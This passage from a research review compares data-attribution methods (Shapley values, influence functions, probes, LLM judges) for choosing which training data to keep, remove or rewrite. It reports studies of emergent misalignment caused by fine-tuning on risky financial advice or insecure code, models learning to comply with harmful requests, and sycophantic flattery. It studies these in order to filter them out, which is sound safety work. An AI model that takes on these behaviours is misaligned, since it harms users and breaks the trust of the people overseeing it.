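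A small change makes the ranking worse than random. If source 3 teaches only 90% of the history questions, its value falls to 0.30, while sources 1 and 2 stay at 0.33. The two highest-valued sources are then 1 and 2, and a model trained on them scores 66.7%. A model trained on either of the other two pairs scores 96.7%, so a random pair averages 86.7%. Training on the two highest-valued sources is therefore the worst choice, even though every value is exactly right.

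Wang and colleagues extend the theorem to a family of scores that includes the effect of leaving out one training example, which influence functions estimate. Leave-one-out scores would do well with the three sources above. Removing source 1 or 2 alone doesn't change accuracy, so source 3 ranks first, and pairing it with either of the others gives 96.7%. But if a fourth source taught only the remaining history questions, removing it would lower accuracy slightly, so it would rank above sources 1 and 2. The top two sources would then teach only history, and a model trained on them would score only 33.3%.

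### When do Shapley values work?

The theorem allows any pattern of accuracies, including ones that no real model would produce. Wang and colleagues therefore also look for conditions under which choosing training examples by Shapley value works well.

One condition is a clear divide between good and bad data. Suppose that replacing a mislabelled example with a clean one never lowers accuracy, whatever else is in the training set. If there are *k* clean examples, the *k* examples with the highest Shapley values are then the best possible subset of that size. This explains why Data Shapley often does well in experiments with deliberately corrupted labels. Success in such a positive control is therefore weak evidence that the method can choose well among examples that are all reasonably good.

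The values also work if each example makes a fixed contribution and accuracy depends only on the total. Accuracy can rise quickly at first and then level off, as long as a higher total never gives lower accuracy. Redundant sources don't make fixed contributions, because what source 2 adds depends on whether source 1 is already there.

A developer can check the condition by fitting a function of this kind to some retrained subsets and measuring its errors. The developer with a retraining bank can do this without any new training. In the paper's experiments, the quality of the fit was strongly related to how well Data Shapley selected data. The check would have given a warning in the 24-group task by Heidari and colleagues, where additive formulas predicted poorly.

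### Scoring each validation question separately

Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, accept that Shapley values can't identify good subsets for arbitrary patterns of accuracy. They argue that real training tasks have more structure, some of which the usual method discards. It averages over all the validation questions before computing the values, so the values don't show which questions each example helps with.

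The NASH method computes a separate Shapley value for each training example on each validation question. For each question, it sums the selected examples' values and applies a function with diminishing returns, so that covering a question a second time adds less to the score than covering a new one. It then sums the results over all the questions and picks examples one at a time, each time choosing the one that increases the total most.

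In the three-source example, sources 1 and 2 each have a value of 0.5 for every arithmetic and biology question. Source 3 has a value of 1 for each history question it teaches. The table uses the square root as the function with diminishing returns and averages the result over the questions.

| Pair | Actual accuracy | Sum of ordinary values | Average with square roots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 66.7% | 0.667 | 0.667 |
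| 1 and 3 | 96.7% | 0.633 | 0.771 |
| 2 and 3 | 96.7% | 0.633 | 0.771 |

The redundant pair ranks higher with the ordinary values, but the two better examples rank higher with the square roots. The square root must be applied to each score separately, because applying it to the total would not change the order of the pairs.

The theory behind NASH assumes that a training example's effect on a given question never changes direction, whatever other data the model trains on. For instance, an example that sometimes turns a wrong answer into a right one must never turn a right answer into a wrong one. Tian and colleagues found few violations in their experiments and report that NASH substantially improved selection across several datasets and models. The assumption could fail for language models if an example helps only alongside others, such as when it uses a term that another document defines.

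LESS already computes a separate score for every pair of query and training example, so a developer could apply diminishing returns to those scores without computing new gradients. The experiments by Nayak and colleagues give some reason to try this. At small budgets, the round-robin rule, which also spreads the selection over the queries, worked better than the doubly greedy one.

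## Do influence-based rankings beat random when choosing what to remove or rewrite?

Removing the right examples may change nothing, because the remaining data can teach the same behaviour. Rosser and Lee tested this on a chat model with several kinds of attribution method and published discouraging results in July 2026.

### Seven behaviours and 25,000 documents

Rosser and Lee started with a mid-trained version of OLMo 3 7B, an open language model. Mid-training is a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning that concentrates on maths, code, instructions and worked reasoning. To save compute, they fine-tuned the model on a 1% sample of the usual data, about 25,000 documents, and trained only a small set of added weights.

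They then picked seven behaviours that the fine-tuned model showed more than the original: using bold text and other formatting, presenting both sides of an argument, citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism, leaning liberal, giving answers friendly to the Chinese Communist Party, telling upset users that their feelings were valid, and refusing harmful requests while steering the user elsewhere.

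Four families of methods ranked the documents for each behaviour:

- **EK-FAC**, the only influence-function method of the four.
- **A probe**, a linear classifier trained to recognise the behaviour in the model's internal activations.
- **Activation shifts**, which compare how fine-tuning changed the activations on a document with how it changed them on prompts that bring out the behaviour.
- **A judge**, the language model Gemini 3 Flash, which read each document and scored it against a written description.

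For each ranking, the researchers removed the top 10% of documents and, in a second pass, the top 25%. They retrained the model, asked it 100 questions about the behaviour, and compared the results with those from removing the same number of documents at random.

Filtering worked only for refusal, where the probe and the judge did best. On the other behaviours, the rankings generally did no better than random removal and often did worse. The result for validating feelings is especially surprising, because only about 50 of the 25,000 documents pair "valid" with a word like "feelings" or "concern", yet removing the top 10% (2,500 documents) of each ranking didn't make the model use the phrase any less.

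### One outlier in 56 comparisons

The only other apparent success was the probe's ranking for ethical frameworks. Rosser and Lee found that this fine-tune had barely turned the original model into an assistant. The retrained model also scored like the original on every other behaviour, so the drop probably had little to do with which documents the probe chose.

Seven behaviours, four families and two removal sizes make 56 comparisons, or 48 without refusal. If all 48 rankings were worthless, an average of 2.4 would still pass at the 5% significance level. The chance of at least one false pass would be 91% if the comparisons were independent. They share random baselines, which changes that chance but not the average. An outlier was therefore to be expected, and any claim based on it would need a correction for multiple comparisons. Failed fine-tunes make outliers more likely. If one retrain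 in 50 failed, 48 retrains would include at least one failure 62% of the time.

Rosser and Lee caught this bad run because its result looked too good. If a fine-tune instead worked unusually well, it would hide a useful ranking's advantage, and nobody would have a reason to investigate. A random-removal run that trained badly would be worse, because it would make every method look useless.

The retrained models could also provide more controls without extra training. At each removal size, 24 models were retrained without documents chosen for one of the six behaviours other than bold formatting. If a ranking for bold formatting beat all 24, its Monte Carlo p-value would be 1/25, or 0.04, compared with 0.5 for beating a single random removal. These controls would be only approximate, because documents chosen for one behaviour may affect another.

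### A test with known harmful documents

Rosser and Lee ran a positive control to check that their methods could work at all. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. Training a model on harmful advice about one narrow subject can make it behave badly on unrelated ones, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Rosser and Lee removed 6,000 examples with each method and measured misalignment in 100 answers to each of eight questions. The last column of the table shows what share of the gap between random removal and the oracle each method closed.

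| Method used for removal | Harmful examples left | Misaligned answers | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 6,000 | 18.72% | – |
| Random | 2,981 | 13.94% | 0% |
| EK-FAC | 1,751 | 12.15% | 13% |
| Activation shifts | 1,942 | 6.14% | 56% |
| Probe | 1,417 | 2.65% | 81% |
| Judge | 163 | 0.00% | 100% |
| Oracle | 0 | 0.00% | 100% |

Removing examples chosen by EK-FAC cut misalignment by about a third, but removing random examples achieved most of that reduction, even though it left the mix of harmful and harmless examples almost unchanged. A likely reason is that removing examples shortened training. Without the random control, the whole reduction would have appeared to come from EK-FAC's choice of examples.

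EK-FAC removed 4,249 of the 6,000 harmful examples, while a random choice would almost never remove more than 3,100. The activation-shift method removed fewer but reduced misalignment much more. If misalignment were proportional to the number of harmful examples left, scaling from the random result would give rates of about 8% for EK-FAC and 9% for activation shifts. The measured rates were 12% and 6%.

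There are several possible reasons. Some of the financial advice may cause much more misalignment than the rest, and EK-FAC may have left those examples in place. It also removed 1,751 harmless conversations, some of which may have counteracted the bad advice. Its scores estimate the effect of slightly changing one example's weight, which is very different from deleting half the data. As in Yu and colleagues' comparison of EK-FAC with keyword search, counting the relevant examples a method finds can't replace retraining.

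The table gives one rate per condition and doesn't show how much that rate varies across retrains. With about 800 answers per model, sampling alone gives the difference between EK-FAC and random a standard error of about 1.7 points, so EK-FAC's 1.8-point lead is no evidence that it beat random. The six-point gap between EK-FAC and activation shifts is too large to come from sampling error alone, but it would be significant only if the standard deviation between retrains were below about 2.6 points. The probe's lead over random would remain significant with a standard deviation of up to 4.9 points, and the judge's with up to 6.

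The control was also much easier than the main experiment. Half of the examples were harmful, they all came from one source, and each method could remove exactly as many examples as there were harmful ones. A closer match would have 250 harmful documents among 25,000 and let each method remove 2,500.

### Would any removal have worked?

Rosser and Lee suggest two explanations for the failures in the main experiment. Fine-tuning may teach each behaviour through faint signals spread over all the documents, so no small subset matters much. Alternatively, the behaviours may already exist in the mid-trained model as part of assistant-like personas, which almost any fine-tuning brings out.

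Their most informative experiment trained the mid-trained model on coding problems alone, and separately on reasoning and science problems alone. Behaviours such as both-sides framing and liberal-leaning answers still appeared. If a behaviour appears even when the model trains only on code, removing a well-chosen quarter of the documents is unlikely to eliminate it. Refusal, the one behaviour that the rankings could filter, didn't increase after training on these narrow datasets. It returned when the researchers added documents that the judge or probe had ranked in the top quarter for refusal.

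The coding result fits both explanations, because the coding problems could contain faint traces of each behaviour. In an experiment that separates the explanations better, the researchers cut off responses from the fully fine-tuned OLMo 3 just before a behaviour appeared and had the mid-trained model continue them. They concluded that most of the behaviours were already present before fine-tuning, though the start of a response may prompt the behaviour. The exceptions were refusal and validating feelings, which fine-tuning seemed to have taught.

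Validating feelings is therefore the hardest failure to explain. When the researchers started from a model that had skipped mid-training, filtering reduced this behaviour somewhat more, especially at 10%. But models with lower behaviour scores were often worse assistants too, so part of that reduction may not be specific to validating feelings.

Low statistical power may explain some of the failures. If each answer either shows the behaviour or doesn't, and about half do, two models tested on 100 independent questions each would have to differ by about 18 percentage points for the difference to be detected reliably. Using the same questions for both models would lower that figure, but training noise would raise it. The fine-tuned model gave usable assistant answers only 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the published OLMo 3, so chance differences in how well each retrained model learned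 to act as an assistant could affect every behaviour score.

However, low power doesn't explain why behaviours appeared after training on code alone, or why the model used bold text just as often after Rosser and Lee stripped the bold markers from its training documents. They also removed progressively more of the documents that the judge had chosen for both-sides framing, and the judge's choices never beat random removal. The evidence suggests that for most of these behaviours, no choice of a quarter of this data would have made a large difference, but it doesn't rule out a ranking that beats random by a few points.

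### Removal when the cause is concentrated

Removal works better when an outcome depends on a small, identifiable part of the data. In *MathaMAGICal*, for example, deleting all the worked examples eliminated an arithmetic skill. The group-removal experiment in *LoRIF* also measures an outcome of this kind, how well GPT-2 predicts ten particular Wikipedia passages. The researchers removed the top-ranked or bottom-ranked examples from a training set of about 233,000 and retrained with three seeds. The table shows how perplexity changed compared with training on all the data.

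| Examples removed | Top of the ranking | Bottom of the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | +0.87 | −0.07 |
| 1% | +2.87 | −0.68 |
| 10% | +7.87 | −2.65 |
| 25% | +13.11 | −4.25 |

The paper acknowledges that these changes include the effect of shorter training. But removing the top or the bottom of the ranking shortens training by the same amount, so if the ranking were worthless, neither removal should do consistently better. Perplexity moved in opposite directions in the two cases, and the gap grew to 17 points at the largest size. This is good evidence that the ranking contains information, although only a comparison with random removals would show how much each end contributes.

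The effect was also concentrated at the very top of the ranking. Removing the top 128 examples raised perplexity about 30 times as much per example as removing the top 25%. LoGRA gave nearly the same results, so the experiment supports both methods but gives little evidence that either is better.

Fine-tuning on a narrow harmful dataset is another concentrated cause. *Concept Influence*, a 2026 study by Kowal, Paulo and colleagues from the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, argues that ordinary influence functions favour training examples that share words with the query. The study replaces the query's gradient with the gradient of a direction in the model's activations that represents a trait, such as "evil". Favouring shared words might also explain EK-FAC's weak result in Rosser and Lee's positive control, though nobody has tested that.

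Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets, including bad medical advice and insecure code, then retrained after removing the most or least influential examples. On all four datasets, their method changed the trait more than ordinary influence functions did. On the insecure code, training on a highly ranked subset gave an "evil" score of about 10%, compared with 1% for the whole dataset. FAR.AI's summary doesn't include a random subset of the same size, but one would probably not score higher than the whole dataset, since random removal lowered misalignment in Rosser and Lee's control.

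A random comparison matters more for the study's other main result, which uses ordinary assistant conversations. The researchers trained a model on the 5% of examples that a probe-like filter rated safest. It gave fewer harmful answers than a model trained on the full dataset and followed instructions equally well. But harmful answers became more common as the amount of training data increased, so a model trained on a random 5% would probably also have given fewer of them.

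Removal can also work on realistic data when the behaviour is specific. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, OLMo 2 7B learned during preference training to comply with certain harmful requests it had previously refused. Removing the examples flagged by a probe and retraining significantly reduced this behaviour.

### Removing documents or suppressing tokens

A whole document may be the wrong unit to remove even when the ranking is informative. If one paragraph of a long web page is toxic, a single score for the page can miss that paragraph or treat the harmless text as equally toxic. This is the problem that *IF-GUIDE* (2025), the study of toxic output by Coalson, Bae and colleagues, set out to solve after deleting whole documents had done little. Its method works as follows:

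1. Compute influence scores for toxic queries, but first subtract the average gradient of non-toxic queries. This lowers the scores of common words such as "the", which influence both kinds of text.
2. Score each token separately instead of adding up the scores for a document.
3. Select dense clusters of the highest-scoring tokens, together with their immediate neighbours. These make up about 2% of all tokens.
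4. Penalise the model for predicting those tokens during training.

This reduced toxicity far more than deleting whole documents had. Matlin and colleagues report that tokens chosen with a 160-million-parameter model also worked for models with up to 1 billion parameters trained on the same text.

However, the two methods differ in both how finely they target toxic text and what they do with it. Deleting a document only withholds its toxic text, while a penalty trains the model against that text. The improvement may therefore come from the penalty as much as from the finer targeting.

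*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* isolates the effect of unit size better, because it compares filtering out tokens with filtering out whole documents. To keep medical capabilities out of a model, token filtering worked as well as document filtering and did less damage to other capabilities. This supports filtering smaller units but not influence scores in particular, since classifiers that need little compute selected the tokens. Matlin and colleagues note that *IF-GUIDE* doesn't show whether the tokens it selects would work better than those selected by such a classifier, once the compute for attribution is included.

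### Rewriting the same examples

*From Reweighting to Rewriting* compares deletion, upweighting and rewriting mainly on abstention, which means declining to answer questions that have no reliable answer. The researchers used EK-FAC and 300 held-out queries to rank the fine-tuning examples, then selected 1,600 from each end. The top examples should encourage abstention, and the bottom ones should discourage it.

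Deleting the selected examples or doubling their weight gave inconsistent results on all four models, and sometimes moved abstention in the opposite direction from what the scores predicted. Replacing the responses in these examples with refusals worked much better. The table shows the percentage of unanswerable questions each model declined to answer.

| Model | No change | Random examples rewritten | Top of the ranking rewritten | Bottom of the ranking rewritten |
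|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4% | 38.5% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5% | 47.6% | 56.1% | 63.2% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0% | 47.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9% | 50.2% | 59.7% | 63.3% |

All eight influence-based selections beat random selection, by 2 to 16 points. If each had an even chance of beating random, all eight would do so about once in 256 experiments. These odds overstate the evidence because the comparisons share baselines and the models' rankings overlap. The models also refused some answerable questions, but the combined score for precision and recall was still higher than with random rewriting in all eight cases.

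Rewriting can work when deletion doesn't because it can change abstention more. Suppose an example at the bottom of the ranking lowers abstention by 1 unit, and the same question with a refusal would raise it by 3. Deleting the example would raise abstention by 1 unit, while rewriting it with a refusal would raise abstention by 4. An example at the top may already contain a refusal, so rewriting it would help less. This could be why the bottom examples worked better on three of the four models.

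The scores largely failed to predict the effects of reweighting, but the ranking did find questions related to unanswerability. On OLMo2-1B, when the new responses were refusals, sorting by the absolute influence score worked about as well as sorting by the signed score.

A probe for unanswerable questions is the obvious alternative that needs little compute. It matched influence when the researchers rewrote responses to discourage abstention, though its advantage faded during training. It did much worse when they rewrote responses as refusals, probably because many of the examples it selected already contained refusals. A fairer alternative would select unanswerable questions whose original responses gave an answer, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

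For safety refusals on OLMo2-7B, the advantage over random was smaller and applied mainly to the top of the ranking. The unmodified model's safety score, averaged over the five benchmarks of harmful requests and jailbreaks, was 80.5%. Rewriting the top examples as refusals raised it to 84.9%, while rewriting random examples gave 79.7%. Rewriting the top examples as refusals also lowered the score on XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses harmless requests, from 51.6% to 25.2%. When the researchers instead rewrote responses to comply with requests, safety fell to 45.5% with the top examples and to 54.9% with either the bottom examples or random ones.

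Changing the content of influential examples doesn't always work in language models either. Infusion, an earlier method that used influence functions to make adversarial edits to training data, reliably changed behaviour only in image models, according to the paper.

### How much data has to change?

The right number of examples to change depends on whether they are being rewritten or deleted. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, the effect of rewriting generally grew as the number of examples rose from 800 to 1,600 to 3,200. Deletion showed no such pattern, so stopping too early doesn't fully explain its failure at 1,600.

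Budget may still explain part of the disagreement about refusal. Deleting the 2.5% of examples that EK-FAC rated most helpful for refusal left the safety score at 79.2%, compared with 77.2% after random deletion, so it weakened refusal less than random deletion. Rosser and Lee reduced refusal by removing 10% or 25% of the documents. But they got their best results with a probe and a judge, on a different model and dataset, so the larger budget may not be why their results differ.

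Before ranking anything, the flattery developer could run a check like the coding experiment by retraining once on only the coding examples, or on another part of the data that contains no flattery. If the model still flatters users on about 20% of prompts, deleting the top 1,000 examples is unlikely to help, however good the ranking is. Rewriting those examples would then be a more promising test, and the control would be to rewrite 1,000 randomly chosen examples in the same way.
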